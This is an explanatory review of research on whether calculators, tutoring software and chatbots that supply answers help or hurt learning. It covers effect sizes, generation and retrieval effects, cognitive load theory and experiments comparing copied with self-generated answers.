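# Do tools that give answers undermine learning? Evidence from calculators, tutoring systems and generative AI

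## Doing well with help and learning to do without it

Calculators, tutoring programs and chatbots can all give students answers to problems they should be learning to solve. Teachers and researchers have disagreed about such tools since the first ones appeared. Supporters argue that students with help get through more work, make fewer mistakes and have less reason to give up. Critics argue that students learn by working out the answer, so those who simply receive it may be no better at solving the next problem.

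A student might use a tool to do twenty equations for homework and get nineteen right, then take an exam on equations three weeks later without the tool. We can't tell from the homework mark whether the student will do better or worse on the exam than if they had done the homework alone. They may have solved every equation and used the tool to check, or copied all twenty answers and made one copying error.

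The tools go back about a century. In the 1920s Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, built a testing device around a typewriter drum and realised that it could also run drill exercises. In the 1950s the behaviourist B. F. Skinner built a teaching machine that showed the correct answer only after the learner had written their own (Molenda, 2008, *Programmed Instruction*). Pocket calculators reached schools from the 1970s. From the 1980s researchers built tutoring software that checked a student's steps in algebra or programming and offered hints. Websites with solutions to textbook exercises came next, then phone apps that solve an equation from a photograph. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students have been able to ask one program for an answer, an explanation or a whole essay in almost any subject.

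In a survey of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way, according to *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, a summary of the survey by CSBA, California's school boards association. When RAND, a US research institute, asked students whether using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, 67 per cent said yes, up from 54 per cent earlier in the year, as eSchool News reported in *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Finding out whether they are right requires testing what students can do, and the result depends a good deal on the kind of test.

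### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of research on memory and physical skills, defines learning as relatively permanent changes in what a person knows or can do. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it, such as marks on a worksheet or typing speed. Nobody can observe learning directly, so a teacher has to infer it from what the student does later, in other circumstances.

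How well someone does with help can understate or overstate how much they are learning. Someone who rides the same bus to work every day gradually learns the route, but nothing in their behaviour shows it until they have to drive. A student who crams, on the other hand, may do well the next morning and remember little a month later.

Practice scores mislead because practice comes with support that students will later lack. The teacher has just shown the method, the chapter title shows which method to use, and the last problem looked much like this one. A tool that supplies answers is an extreme form of such support. Soderstrom and Bjork wrote before chatbots, and most of the research they reviewed was on topics such as how to space out practice, but their distinction between performance and learning extends easily to these tools. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using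 generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) applies it to students who write and search for information with ChatGPT.

Assisted performance is how well a student does while the tool is available, and an unaided test is one the student takes without it. An unaided test does not necessarily measure learning in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense, because they also count scores from immediately after practice as performance. A quiz in the last ten minutes of a lesson, with all laptops shut, therefore still measures performance. It is much better evidence of learning than a score earned with the tool open, but it can overstate the benefits of a method that leaves only a short-lived memory, or understate those of a method whose effects show up later.

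This is why researchers are interested in retention, meaning what a student can still do after a delay of days or longer. Pan and Bjork (2020) are concerned with delays of weeks, months and years. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, which covers physiotherapy and medical training, reports that trainers of physical skills also put a rest, usually of a few hours or days, between the last practice attempt and the retention test so that temporary effects can fade. Soderstrom and Bjork advise experimenters to measure at both short and long delays, since a method can look good at one and bad at the other.

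Transfer is success on problems that differ from the ones practised. Suppose a student has practised equations like 3x + 5 = 20. Solving 4x + 7 = 31 takes the same two steps with new numbers. Solving 5x − 4 = 2x + 11 takes an extra step, because x appears on both sides. If a taxi charges 5 dollars plus 3 dollars a mile, working out how far 20 dollars will take you means solving the original equation, but the student has to recognise that. Transfer is a matter of degree, and researchers draw the line in different places. Some would call solving the equation with x on both sides transfer, and others would call it a plain test of the skill.

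### An invented example, and the meaning of an effect size

In a made-up experiment, a researcher recruits 400 fourteen-year-olds who are about to practise linear equations. She randomly assigns 200 to use a tool that shows the answer on request and 200 to work without it. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average, so any later gap comes from either the tool or luck. Everyone practises for two weeks and, a week after that, takes an unaided test with new equations. The standard deviation is 20 marks in all three rows.

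| Invented average scores, out of 100 | Practised with the tool | Practised without it | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before practice | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice (only the first group has the tool) | 75 | 60 | +15 | +0.75 SD |
| Unaided test a week later | 50 | 55 | −5 | −0.25 SD |

A researcher who stopped after the second row would recommend the tool. The third row points the other way.

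The last column is the usual currency of education research. The standard deviation, or SD, is a measure of how spread out the scores are; when scores form a bell curve, about two thirds of students lie within one SD of the average. The effect size is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the SD:

effect size = (average with the tool − average without it) ÷ SD

The tool group therefore scored 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 SD above the comparison group during practice and 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 SD below it on the unaided test. If scores were normally distributed, the average student in the tool group outscored about 77 per cent of the comparison group during practice and about 40 per cent on the unaided test, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

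The effect size of −0.25 means that the students who used the tool ended up behind where they would probably have been without it, not that they lost knowledge. Both groups started at 40 marks, and the group with the tool gained 10 while the other gained 15. Only a comparison group can show this difference. A teacher whose whole class used the tool would see marks rise from 40 to 50 and might reasonably be pleased.

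Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare results from tests that use different scales. In *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, Lipsey and colleagues (2012) imagine a school superintendent who reads that a vocabulary programme raised the average reading score from 703 to 718 and cannot tell whether that is a large gain. Effect sizes help, but they depend on who is in the sample. If the invented students had all come from one ability group, with an SD of 10, the same five marks would equal 0.5 SD.

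The size of an effect also doesn't show how certain it is. With 25 students in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of five marks or more, in either direction, over a third of the time. With 1,000 in each group, it would almost never produce a gap that large. Statistical significance concerns how easily chance could produce a result, and Lipsey and colleagues warn against reading a "very significant" result as a large one.

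Many researchers still judge effect sizes by the labels of the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lipsey and colleagues compare this to judging a child's height against that of all vertebrate mammals. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, collected 747 randomised trials that used standardised achievement tests and found a median effect of 0.10 SD. Kraft proposes calling effects under 0.05 small and those of 0.20 or more large. For comparison, pupils aged about ten or eleven gain about 0.40 SD or less over a school year.

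By that standard the invented −0.25 would be a large harm, but Kraft's thresholds apply to broad standardised tests. Effects are often two to four times larger on tests that researchers write to cover exactly the material practised, and they tend to be larger straight after the teaching than months later. A result of −0.25 on a short quiz about last week's equations is therefore less serious than −0.25 on a national exam.

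### What a tool can supply

"Using a tool" covers several quite different kinds of help. A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 might add the 5 instead of subtracting it and get 8⅓.

Right/wrong feedback marks the 8⅓ as wrong and gives no further help. A hint adds some guidance, perhaps a question about how to get rid of the 5. A final answer is "x = 5" with no steps. A worked solution also shows the steps: subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3 to get x = 5. Finally, the tool can produce a finished piece of work, such as the whole sheet of twenty or, in another subject, an essay or a computer program. The student may then be outsourcing, which means having the tool do the assigned work for them.

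Education researchers have long sorted help this way. Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, ranks types of feedback roughly by how much information they contain, from whether an answer is right or wrong, through the correct answer and the location of an error, up to hints and detailed diagnosis of a misconception. Shute groups worked examples with hints, as help that avoids stating the correct answer. That makes sense if the example solves a similar problem, but a student can copy a worked solution to the assigned one.

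The line between hints and answers is also blurry. Tutoring programs typically give hints in a sequence that starts vague and gets more specific each time the student asks. The last one, which researchers call the bottom-out hint, usually states the answer, so a student who clicks quickly through the whole sequence is in effect asking for the answer.

The timing of an answer matters as much as its content. Most of what Shute reviews is feedback given after the student has tried something. Skinner's machine also required the learner to write a response before the answer appeared. A calculator or chatbot will give the answer to someone who has attempted nothing. The same "x = 5" can check a student's finished work or replace that work, so a finding about answers given after an attempt may not hold for answers given before one.

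Older tools mostly offered one or two of these kinds of help. A basic calculator gives final answers to arithmetic and leaves the student to decide what to calculate. Chatbots can give all of them, depending on the request. *The generative paradox* (2026) describes the move from help with separate tasks towards complete explanations, proofs and code as the new design problem for AI in education. If we know only that students "used ChatGPT", we therefore know little about what help they had.

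### What the test allows

If the first group in the invented experiment could keep the tool on the final test, it might average 76, while the other group, still without it, averaged 55 as before. The effect size would then be 21 ÷ 20, or +1.05 SD, instead of −0.25 SD. The students and the two weeks of practice would be the same, but the researcher would now be measuring how much better people do on equations with the tool than without it.

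Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is working with it, from effects *of* a technology, which carry over when the person later works without it. A tool could have a large positive effect of one kind and a negative effect of the other.

For some purposes, it matters little whether people can work without a tool that will always be available. An employer who wants correct invoices should judge the clerk and the software together, and Salomon and colleagues treat the combination of person and machine as a legitimate thing to evaluate. Unaided ability matters more in school, because many exams exclude the tool and much later material assumes that students are already fluent in the earlier material. Somebody also has to be able to tell when the machine's output is wrong or irrelevant, which is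 why *The generative paradox* argues that better AI products make it more important for people to keep practising the skills needed to govern them.

In a third possible design, both groups have the tool on the test. This shows whether practising with the tool made students better at working with it. That is worth knowing if the exam will allow the tool, as some mathematics exams allow calculators.

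Published work does not always distinguish between these designs. Yan and colleagues criticise an analysis that pooled 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools to measure "student learning" but reported gains in "academic performance". They think the gains probably reflect success on the immediate task, and they want researchers to use retention and transfer tests and follow students for longer.

Schools also mix the two measures when they calculate course grades. Suppose homework counts for 40 per cent of the grade and the unaided exam for 60 per cent. With the invented scores from before, the students who practised with the tool get 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50 = 60, and those who practised without it get 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 55 = 57. The group that learned less gets the better grade, so a researcher who judged the tool by course grades would conclude that it had helped.

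## What theories of learning predict when the answer is supplied

Nearly everyone expects a tool that gives answers to raise scores during practice, but theories of learning differ on how students will do on a later unaided test. Some predict that students who could get answers on request will do worse, while others predict that they will do better, at least if they are beginners. The disagreement is about how much a student learns from working out an answer, from trying and failing to find one, and from reading one.

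### Why working out the answer might matter

People usually remember an answer better if they produced it than if someone supplied it. Psychologists call this the generation effect, and the classic experiments are by Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf (1978). In a typical study, one group fills in the missing letters of ALC-H-L, another group reads the complete word, and both try to remember it later. The average effect across 86 studies is 0.40 SD (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018, *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*). *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning* also applies the term to finding the solution to a problem instead of being shown it, which is the case that matters for homework.

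Psychologists have offered several explanations for why people remember words they produce better than words they read. Producing a word may take more effort than reading it. Searching for the word may connect it with things the person already knows, which would explain why the effect disappears with made-up words, a result reported in *From Thought to Senses*. Or people may remember best when they practise the mental operation that the test demands.

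The effort explanation looks weak. It predicts that harder generation tasks produce bigger effects, but *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* reports that a meta-analysis by McCurdy and colleagues found no such pattern. The same analysis found that the effect was about twice as large when each participant generated some items and read others as when separate groups did one or the other, possibly because people who do both concentrate on the items they have to complete and neglect the rest. A student who takes every answer from a tool resembles someone in an all-reading group, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how homework tools affect learning.

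Retrieval practice means trying to recall something already studied instead of reading it again. In *Test-enhanced learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read short passages on scientific topics and then either reread them or take recall tests. Students who had reread repeatedly remembered more on a final test five minutes later. When the final test came days later, those who had practised recall did substantially better, although the rereaders had been more confident that they would remember.

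Exposure can't explain this result, because rereading shows a student the whole passage again, while a recall test without feedback brings back only what they already remember. The usual explanation is that recalling something makes it easier to recall later, especially when recalling it takes some effort. Soderstrom, Kerr and Bjork (2016) describe an experiment with word pairs that separated studying from recalling. Participants who kept being tested on pairs they had already got right remembered about 80 per cent of them at the end. Those who stopped being tested on such pairs remembered 33 to 36 per cent, whether or not they kept studying them.

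A tool that shows the answer replaces recall with rereading. William James described the problem in 1890, in a passage that Roediger and Karpicke quote in their review of research on testing. He wrote that people learning a text by heart who look at the page when they can nearly recall the words will "very likely need the book once more".

Robert Bjork groups both effects under the name "desirable difficulties", conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but improve retention and transfer. Spacing practice over time is another example. The idea predicts the pattern in the invented experiment, where the students with the tool were ahead in practice and behind a week later. Many difficulties don't help learning, though, such as a textbook in a language the student can't read. Chen and colleagues object that Bjork's framework has no way to measure how difficult material is, which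 makes it hard to know in advance which difficulties will help.

How much these predictions matter in practice depends on how often students ask for the answer. In a 2016 review, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert use the term cognitive offloading for physical actions that reduce the mental demands of a task, such as setting a phone reminder instead of remembering an appointment. They argue that people decide whether to offload partly by judging how well they would do unaided, and that these judgements can be wrong. Offloading does no harm when only the result matters, as with the appointment, but a student who offloads an equation skips the mental work the teacher assigned it for.

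*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) describes an account by Vincent Aleven and colleagues in which students overuse answers when help is too easy to get, and give up on repairing their mistakes when getting help takes too much effort.

### Why a beginner might learn more from a solution

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began developing in the 1980s, is based on the limits of working memory. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about, and it can handle only a few new items at once. This limit does not apply to familiar material, because a person can retrieve a whole pattern from long-term memory and treat it as one item.

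Chen and colleagues, including Sweller, use the equation 2x + 5 = 3 as an example. A beginner has to keep track of each symbol and how it relates to the others, which makes over a dozen connected elements, while someone fluent in algebra sees one familiar object. The theory's term for this connectedness is "element interactivity", and it differs from difficulty in the ordinary sense. Memorising a long list of foreign words may be much harder than learning to solve the equation, but it strains working memory less, because the student can learn each word separately.

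Without guidance, a beginner has to search for a solution. They compare the equation with the goal of having x alone on one side, try a step that might bring them closer, and check whether it helped. This search takes up the working memory they would need to notice the general method, so they may eventually reach x = −1 and be no better at solving the next equation. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, warn that after a lot of floundering, students may not even remember how they solved the problem.

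A worked solution saves a student from having to find the steps, so they can think about why, in an equation like 2x + 5 = 11, subtracting 5 comes before dividing by 2. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* reviews research showing that people learn from full solutions only when they explain the reason for each step to themselves.

Similar reasoning supports giving routine steps to a tool. Suppose a student is learning to turn the taxi problem into an equation, and the fare is 4.85 dollars plus 2.35 dollars a mile. Doing the division by hand takes attention away from the part they are trying to learn, and using a calculator avoids this. But the theory also suggests caution, because experts find equations easy as a result of having stored the routines in long-term memory, and a student who never practises division never gets that advantage.

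### Expertise reversal

Cognitive load theory implies that students should see the solution, whereas the generation effect suggests that they should find it themselves. Researchers usually reconcile the two through expertise reversal, the finding that help which benefits beginners stops helping more knowledgeable learners or hurts them.

A student who can already solve 2x + 5 = 3 gains nothing from reading the steps, which takes time and attention and replaces a chance to practise retrieving the method. A beginner has no method to retrieve yet, so reading the solution teaches them something new and takes away much less practice.

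Chen and colleagues summarise geometry experiments in which beginners did better by generating answers when learning formulas, but by studying worked examples when applying them to problems. More advanced students, who found both tasks simple, did better by generating answers.

There are reasons to be careful with this account. Much of the evidence comes from Sweller and his co-workers. Researchers also have to estimate the number of interacting elements themselves, so they can call material complex after it has failed to show a generation effect. Recall practice worked with Roediger and Karpicke's science passages, even though these were more complicated than word lists. McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, compared four kinds of instructional material and found that worked examples were the most efficient in time and mental effort. Expertise reversal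 predicts that the materials would affect students with high and low prior knowledge differently, but they did not.

The amount of practice may matter as much as what students know at the start. Lee and Anderson describe two studies in which Brunstein and colleagues taught college students to solve equations in an unfamiliar graphical format. In the first, students without instruction made the most errors early on and the fewest later. In the second, which gave students a quarter as many problems, about half of those without instruction felt lost and wanted to quit, and the rest did worse than students who had received direct instruction.

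### The assistance dilemma, with numbers

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, coined the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding when instruction should give help and when it should withhold it. According to *Assistance dilemma*, a short statement from LearnLab, a research centre in Pittsburgh, too little help can leave students floundering, frustrated and wasting time, while too much can reduce their engagement or prevent lasting memories. LearnLab's companion entry, *Assistance*, equates the amount of help with the probability that a student performs well during training. By that definition, good performance with help shows only that students had a lot of help.

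Koedinger and Aleven wrote a further paper with Philip Pavlik and Bruce McLaren in 2008. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, then proposed a general formula for the trade-off. In words, it amounts to:

learning per minute = (P × gain from success + (1 − P) × gain from failure) ÷ (P × time for success + (1 − P) × time for failure)

P is the chance that the student succeeds. The numerator is the average gain from one attempt, and the denominator is the average time an attempt takes.

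In a made-up example, solving an equation adds 6 points to a student's score on a later unaided test and takes 2 minutes. Failing to solve it and then seeing the final answer adds 2 points and takes 4 minutes. Carefully studying a worked solution without trying first adds 4 points in 3 minutes, or 1.33 points a minute.

Suppose a student gains 6 points of learning in 2 minutes by solving an equation, 2 points in 4 minutes by trying and failing, and 1.33 points a minute by studying worked solutions. A student with a 20 per cent chance of solving each equation gains on average 2.8 points in 3.6 minutes, or 0.78 a minute, and would learn faster from worked solutions. A student with an 80 per cent chance gains 5.2 points in 2.4 minutes, or 2.17 a minute, and would learn faster by trying the equations. The two methods are equally good for a student with a 50 per cent chance.

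The table also includes two other ways of working. Some students study the worked solution only after failing to solve the problem, which takes 7 minutes in total and gains them, say, 6 points. Others copy the final answer, which takes 15 seconds and gains them 0.1 points.

| What the student does | 20% chance of success: points a minute | 20%: points from 20 equations | 80% chance of success: points a minute | 80%: points from 20 equations |
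|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, sees the final answer if wrong | 0.78 | 56 | 2.17 | 104 |
| Tries, studies the worked solution if wrong | 1.00 | 120 | 2.00 | 120 |
| Studies the worked solution without trying | 1.33 | 80 | 1.33 | 80 |
| Copies the final answer | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | 2 |

For the weaker student, the best method depends on whether the teacher sets an hour of work or a sheet of twenty equations. The student gains the most points per minute by studying solutions straight away, which gives 80 points in one hour for the whole sheet. Trying each equation first and then studying the solution gives 120 points but takes two hours. Comparing points per minute counts the time a tool saves as a benefit, but saved time adds to learning only if the student uses it to learn. Most homework is a fixed sheet, and a student who finishes early may well stop.

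Students probably learn little from solving a problem they were nearly certain to get right, but with fixed gains the formula would always favour the easiest practice. If such a success earned 1 point instead of 6, a student with a 99 per cent chance of success would earn only 0.5 points a minute. Pavlik and Koedinger therefore expect learning to follow an upside-down U, with too much help as bad as too little.

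Eglington and Pavlik (2020), in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, looked for the level of difficulty at which practice is most effective. Participants practised Japanese–English word pairs while a program estimated their chance of recalling each one and chose the pair closest to, but below, a target. With targets of 86 and 94 per cent, people remembered 48 and 47 per cent of the pairs on the final test, about 1.4 times as many as with a target of 40 per cent or a fixed schedule. A target of 98 per cent was also worse, apparently because people spent too long on a few pairs they already knew.

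The best success rate was high because each mistake took up time, including four seconds of feedback, and people learned a lot from getting a pair right. Eglington and Pavlik expect lower targets to work better where failures teach more or take less time. Problem solving may be such a case. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) reports a study of hints in which students learned most when their predicted chance of success was 50 per cent.

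Researchers now also train AI tutors to find the balance by trial and error. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a tutor earns a reward based on how much the student improves between tests before and after the conversation, with no reward for individual replies. The student is a language model with fixed parameters, so the method can't measure what a person would remember a week later.

### Where the predictions differ

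The theories disagree most about beginners. Cognitive load theory predicts that worked solutions will help them, but will help students who already know the method less, or even set them back. The generation effect and retrieval practice suggest that stronger students lose the most from being given answers, since they could have produced most of them themselves. None of the theories gives much reason to expect a beginner to learn a method from a final answer alone, because it contains no steps. (Vocabulary and multiplication facts are different, because the answer is what the student needs to know.) A tool that shows only "x = −1" should therefore do worse than one that shows the working, especially for weak students.

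If the research on impasses is right, trying a problem before seeing the answer should matter a great deal. An impasse is the point where a student's own methods can't produce the next step. Kurt VanLehn and colleagues found that human tutors' explanations worked best when they came after an impasse, according to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026). Cognitive load theory gives a reason to doubt that trying first helps beginners, whose failed attempts may only waste time and working memory.

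Studies of "productive failure", in which students attempt a problem before being taught the method, suggest that the attempt helps only if later teaching pulls their ideas together, as *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) points out. The same paper notes that students whose tutor asks questions but gives no help often turn to other tools. A fair experiment would give two groups the same worked solution and let only one try the problem first.

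The result should also depend on which step the tool replaces. Cognitive load theory predicts a benefit when a calculator divides 15.15 by 2.35 for a student who is learning to set up equations, because division isn't the skill being taught. The theories of generation and retrieval predict harm when the calculator does this in a lesson on division. A chatbot can replace either step, and a student who photographs the taxi problem gets both the equation and the division in one reply. Readers can't tell these cases apart in studies that don't record what the test measured and which part of that the tool did.

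The benefits of retrieval practice appear late, so the delay before the test matters. In experiments on memory for simple actions, *The Direct Testing Effect Is Pervasive in Action Memory* found that people who restudied did better on an immediate test than people who practised recalling. Their lead shrank after one week, and in a third experiment with a two-week delay, the people who had practised recalling did better. If supplying the answer works like restudying, a tool that does so will compare best with recall practice on the day of the lesson and worse as the weeks pass.

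Cognitive load theory doesn't predict such a reversal for beginners with complex material. In a study of electrical fault-finding that Chen and colleagues cite, learners given only worked examples did no better on an immediate test than those given a mix of examples and problems, but they did better on a delayed test. By contrast, Lee and Anderson describe a study in which Dean and Kuhn taught fourth-graders to design fair experiments, and the advantage of direct instruction had disappeared by the tests after the eleventh week unless the children also practised. But the instruction group had one session and the practice group had twelve, so the study can't separate the effect of the kind of teaching from that of the amount of practice.

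## Laboratory experiments on seeing the answer or working it out

The designers of the first teaching machines already had to decide when a student should see the answer. *Teaching Machines* (Skinner, 1958) describes a model of Pressey's device that put multiple-choice questions to students who had studied the material elsewhere. The student pressed a key to choose an answer, and the device counted each wrong choice as an error and moved on to the next question only after the right one. Someone who knew nothing could therefore reach the end by trying every key, but would finish with a high error count.

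Skinner wanted students to write their answers so that they would practise recalling them, which is harder than recognising them in a list. He also worried that students would remember plausible wrong options. His machine for older students held a disk with 30 short items and showed them one at a time through a window. One item in a physics lesson reads "A candle flame is hot. It is a(n) ___ source of light." The student wrote a word on a paper strip and lifted a lever. This uncovered the correct word, "incandescent", and moved the student's answer under a transparent cover so that it could be read but not changed. If the two matched, the student pushed the lever sideways, which punched a hole in the strip and kept that item from coming up again. Missed items came back on the next round, because a student who has just seen the right answer must try again to show whether they know it.

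Skinner was willing to give students help. To teach the spelling of "manufacture", his program had a child copy the word, then copy parts of it, then fill in missing letters, and finally write the whole word in a sentence. He wanted each step to be so small that the student nearly always succeeded, and he saw no evidence that people forget easy lessons faster. This conflicts with Bjork's later idea of desirable difficulties. But Skinner took seriously the worry that students would come to depend on the machine, so he proposed to "wean" them by removing the help in the last stages of a program.

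Skinner had little evidence that any of this worked. Nearly 200 Harvard and Radcliffe students had used the machines for part of a course, and they said they learned much more in less time than by ordinary study. He did not test them on the material, and he had no comparison group.

Workbooks would have been cheaper than teaching machines, but Skinner rejected them because neighbouring items were often so similar that one gave away the answer to another. Molenda recounts that within a few years developers were printing programmed lessons as books and trusting readers not to peek at the answers. Whether that trust was wise depends on how much peeking reduces learning.

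### When learners can look first

Richard Anderson, Raymond Kulhavy and Thomas Andre used a computer to control exactly when students saw the correct answers. *Conditions under which feedback facilitates learning from programmed lessons* (1972), which followed their *Feedback procedures in programmed instruction* (1971), reported on 119 college students who worked through an introduction to population genetics. Students who saw the correct answers after responding did significantly better on the test that followed than those who saw them before.

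Both groups of students got the answers, so the difference between them came from when they saw them. A student who sees the missing word first can fill in the blank without reading the sentence around it, and can finish a lesson on genetics while thinking about something else. The experiment tested students only once, right after a single lesson, so it can't show whether the gap lasted.

In 1991 Robert Bangert-Drowns and colleagues pooled 40 studies of feedback. According to Shute, they found generally weak effects on achievement, and even weaker effects in studies that let learners look up the answer before responding ("presearch availability"). They concluded that feedback helps learners who think about it but can hold back those who use it to avoid thinking.

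That comparison is less controlled than the genetics experiment, because the studies in which learners could peek may have differed from the others in many ways. Shute also mentions another explanation, that seeing the answer early may act as a preview that helps people remember it for a short while, leaving less for the feedback to add. Peeking would then look harmful in the pooled figures partly because the comparison groups had benefited too. The 1972 result makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, since the same answers led to different scores depending on when they appeared.

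Learners usually benefit from seeing the answer after they have made an attempt. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) note that feedback containing the correct response works much better than a bare "right" or "wrong". The best time to give it is less clear. Smith and Kimball (2010) trace one line of research to the early 1960s, when Yvonne Brackbill and colleagues expected immediate feedback to be best for schoolchildren but found that delaying it generally improved scores on a later test. Other studies favour immediate feedback, especially on difficult tasks, and Shute calls the findings on timing inconsistent. One possible reason is that immediate feedback ties the answer firmly to the question but can also lead learners to rely on information they won't have later.

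Trying to answer a question can help people learn even when they have little chance of getting it right. In experiments on "pretesting", people try to answer questions about material they have not yet studied, and mostly get them wrong. If they then study the correct answers, they often remember the material better than people who spent the time reading instead. Researchers have found this with word pairs, trivia facts and passages of text. Cognitive load theory raises doubts about whether beginners gain anything from trying first. They seem to when learning facts, but a wrong guess at a trivia question takes a few seconds and puts little strain on working memory, unlike ten minutes stuck on an algebra problem.

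### Copying an answer or calculating it

Arithmetic offers a simple way to test whether a person who works out 14 × 9 learns more than one who copies 126. In *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* (McNamara and Healy, 1998), 64 psychology students practised 20 multiplication problems ten times each. Half the problems were easy, such as 40 × 9, and half were hard, such as 14 × 9. One group saw the complete equation and typed it out. The other saw only the problem, typed it and supplied the answer. The computer showed the correct equation after a mistake.

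Before and after practice, everyone took a test that didn't show the answers. Students who had worked out the answers improved more in both accuracy and speed on the hard problems than students who had copied them. The two kinds of practice worked equally well for the easy problems.

McNamara and Healy had already run a longer study in which college students practiced single-digit problems such as 3 × 5, either copying the answers or calculating them. The students trained for three one-hour sessions and took another test a month later. Both groups got faster and kept almost all of their gains over the month, with no difference between them. McNamara and Healy argue that working out an answer helps when it makes people build a mental procedure they lack, which college students don't need to do for problems they have known since childhood.

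In a second experiment, 24 students learned new material, 30 invented "foreign" words for common English nouns. After ten minutes of study they had 14 rounds of practice over two days. One group wrote the English word, saw the foreign one and copied it. The other had to write down the foreign word, or a guess, before seeing it. On average the students knew a third of the words before practice, 89 per cent straight after it and 71 per cent a week later. The group that had to try first gained more, and its lead had not shrunk significantly after the week.

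However, students in the copying group who invented memory aids to link the words did as well as those who had tried first. So copying doesn't prevent learning, but it lets people finish the task without doing anything that helps them remember. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the researchers assigned students to groups by time of arrival, which is less reliable than a random draw.

### Alphabet arithmetic with a calculator

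Experiments with ordinary sums are difficult because people have already practised them for years. Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs (2008), in *Why Do The Math?*, avoided this problem by using alphabet arithmetic, which nobody learns at school. In these sums, A + 4 = E because E is four letters after A. Anyone who knows the alphabet can work out the answers by counting, and with enough repetition people begin to remember them, much as children do with 5 + 3.

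Each of the 32 undergraduates practised in both ways. They learned six problems by counting in their heads and another six with a "calculator", a laptop on which they pressed G and then +4 to see K. The researchers varied which set and which method came first, so that neither the order nor an easy set of letters could explain the result. Comparing people with themselves also removes much of the noise from differences in people's speed.

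Each set appeared 36 times, which makes 216 answers for each kind of practice. Participants said every answer aloud and then saw the complete sum on the screen for a second and a half. They therefore saw every correct answer equally often in both kinds of practice, so any difference on the test had to come from how they had reached it. In the calculator condition, they had to use the calculator every time, even for sums they believed they knew.

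The unaided test came right after each kind of practice. It had the six practised problems and six new ones, each shown twice.

| Measure | Practised with the calculator | Practised in the head |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers during practice | 99.4% | 92.6% |
| Participants' own estimate of facts memorised, out of 6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Correct on the unaided test, practised and new problems together | 86.4% | 90.5% |
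| Average response time on the test | 2.75 seconds | 2.49 seconds |
| Practised problems that participants said they recalled on the test | 48.4% | 69.5% |

People were more accurate when practising with the calculator, making almost no mistakes, but on the unaided test they scored four percentage points lower after calculator practice than after mental practice. That is about one more mistake on a test of 24 answers. The whole gap came from the practised problems, as the kind of practice made no difference on new ones. Pyke and colleagues report that after mental practice people were 10 per cent more accurate on practised problems than on new ones, or roughly 95 per cent against 86. After calculator practice they did no better on problems they had seen 36 times than on problems they had never seen.

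Mental practice could have made people faster and more accurate at counting through the alphabet, or they might have stopped counting because they remembered the answers. The researchers could distinguish these because counting four letters takes longer than counting two, while remembering takes about the same time for either. On the test, people still took longer over the +4 problems than the +2 problems if they had practised them with the calculator, so they were evidently still counting. For problems they had practised in their heads, the difference had disappeared. People had not become better at counting, since they were no faster or more accurate on new problems. Pyke and colleagues point out that undergraduates may already count through the alphabet as well as they ever will, so this experiment had little chance of detecting an improvement in that skill.

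The calculator saved little time. It was faster at first, but by the last third of practice people were answering in their heads faster than they could press two keys.

Participants misjudged how much they had learned. After practising with the calculator, they thought they had memorised 65 per cent of the facts, but on the test they said they had recalled only 48 per cent. After mental practice, they estimated 55 per cent and recalled 70. Roediger and Karpicke's students were similarly overconfident about passages they had reread. Pyke and colleagues suggest that people find an answer on a calculator familiar and take this as a sign that they could have produced it. Someone who counts in their head finds out each time whether they knew the answer.

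The participants' reports need some caution. When they said after each answer whether they had known it from memory, the results were about the same for the two kinds of practice. On the test, participants also claimed to have recalled answers to problems they had never seen, 21 per cent after calculator practice and 13 per cent after mental practice. Pyke and colleagues think that counting two letters on from G can be so quick that it feels like remembering. The response times are better evidence because they don't depend on participants knowing how they reached an answer.

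It's also possible that the calculator users had learned the facts in a way the test didn't detect. They might have been able to say whether G + 4 = K was true without being able to produce the K. That would be somewhat useful for checking a machine's output, but less useful in an exam.

### Letting people choose

Participants must use the calculator every time, whereas in ordinary life someone who remembers 6 × 7 doesn't usually reach for one. The rule also removes any reason to try to remember. So the experiment doesn't show whether calculators get in the way of learning or whether people don't learn facts they never try to recall.

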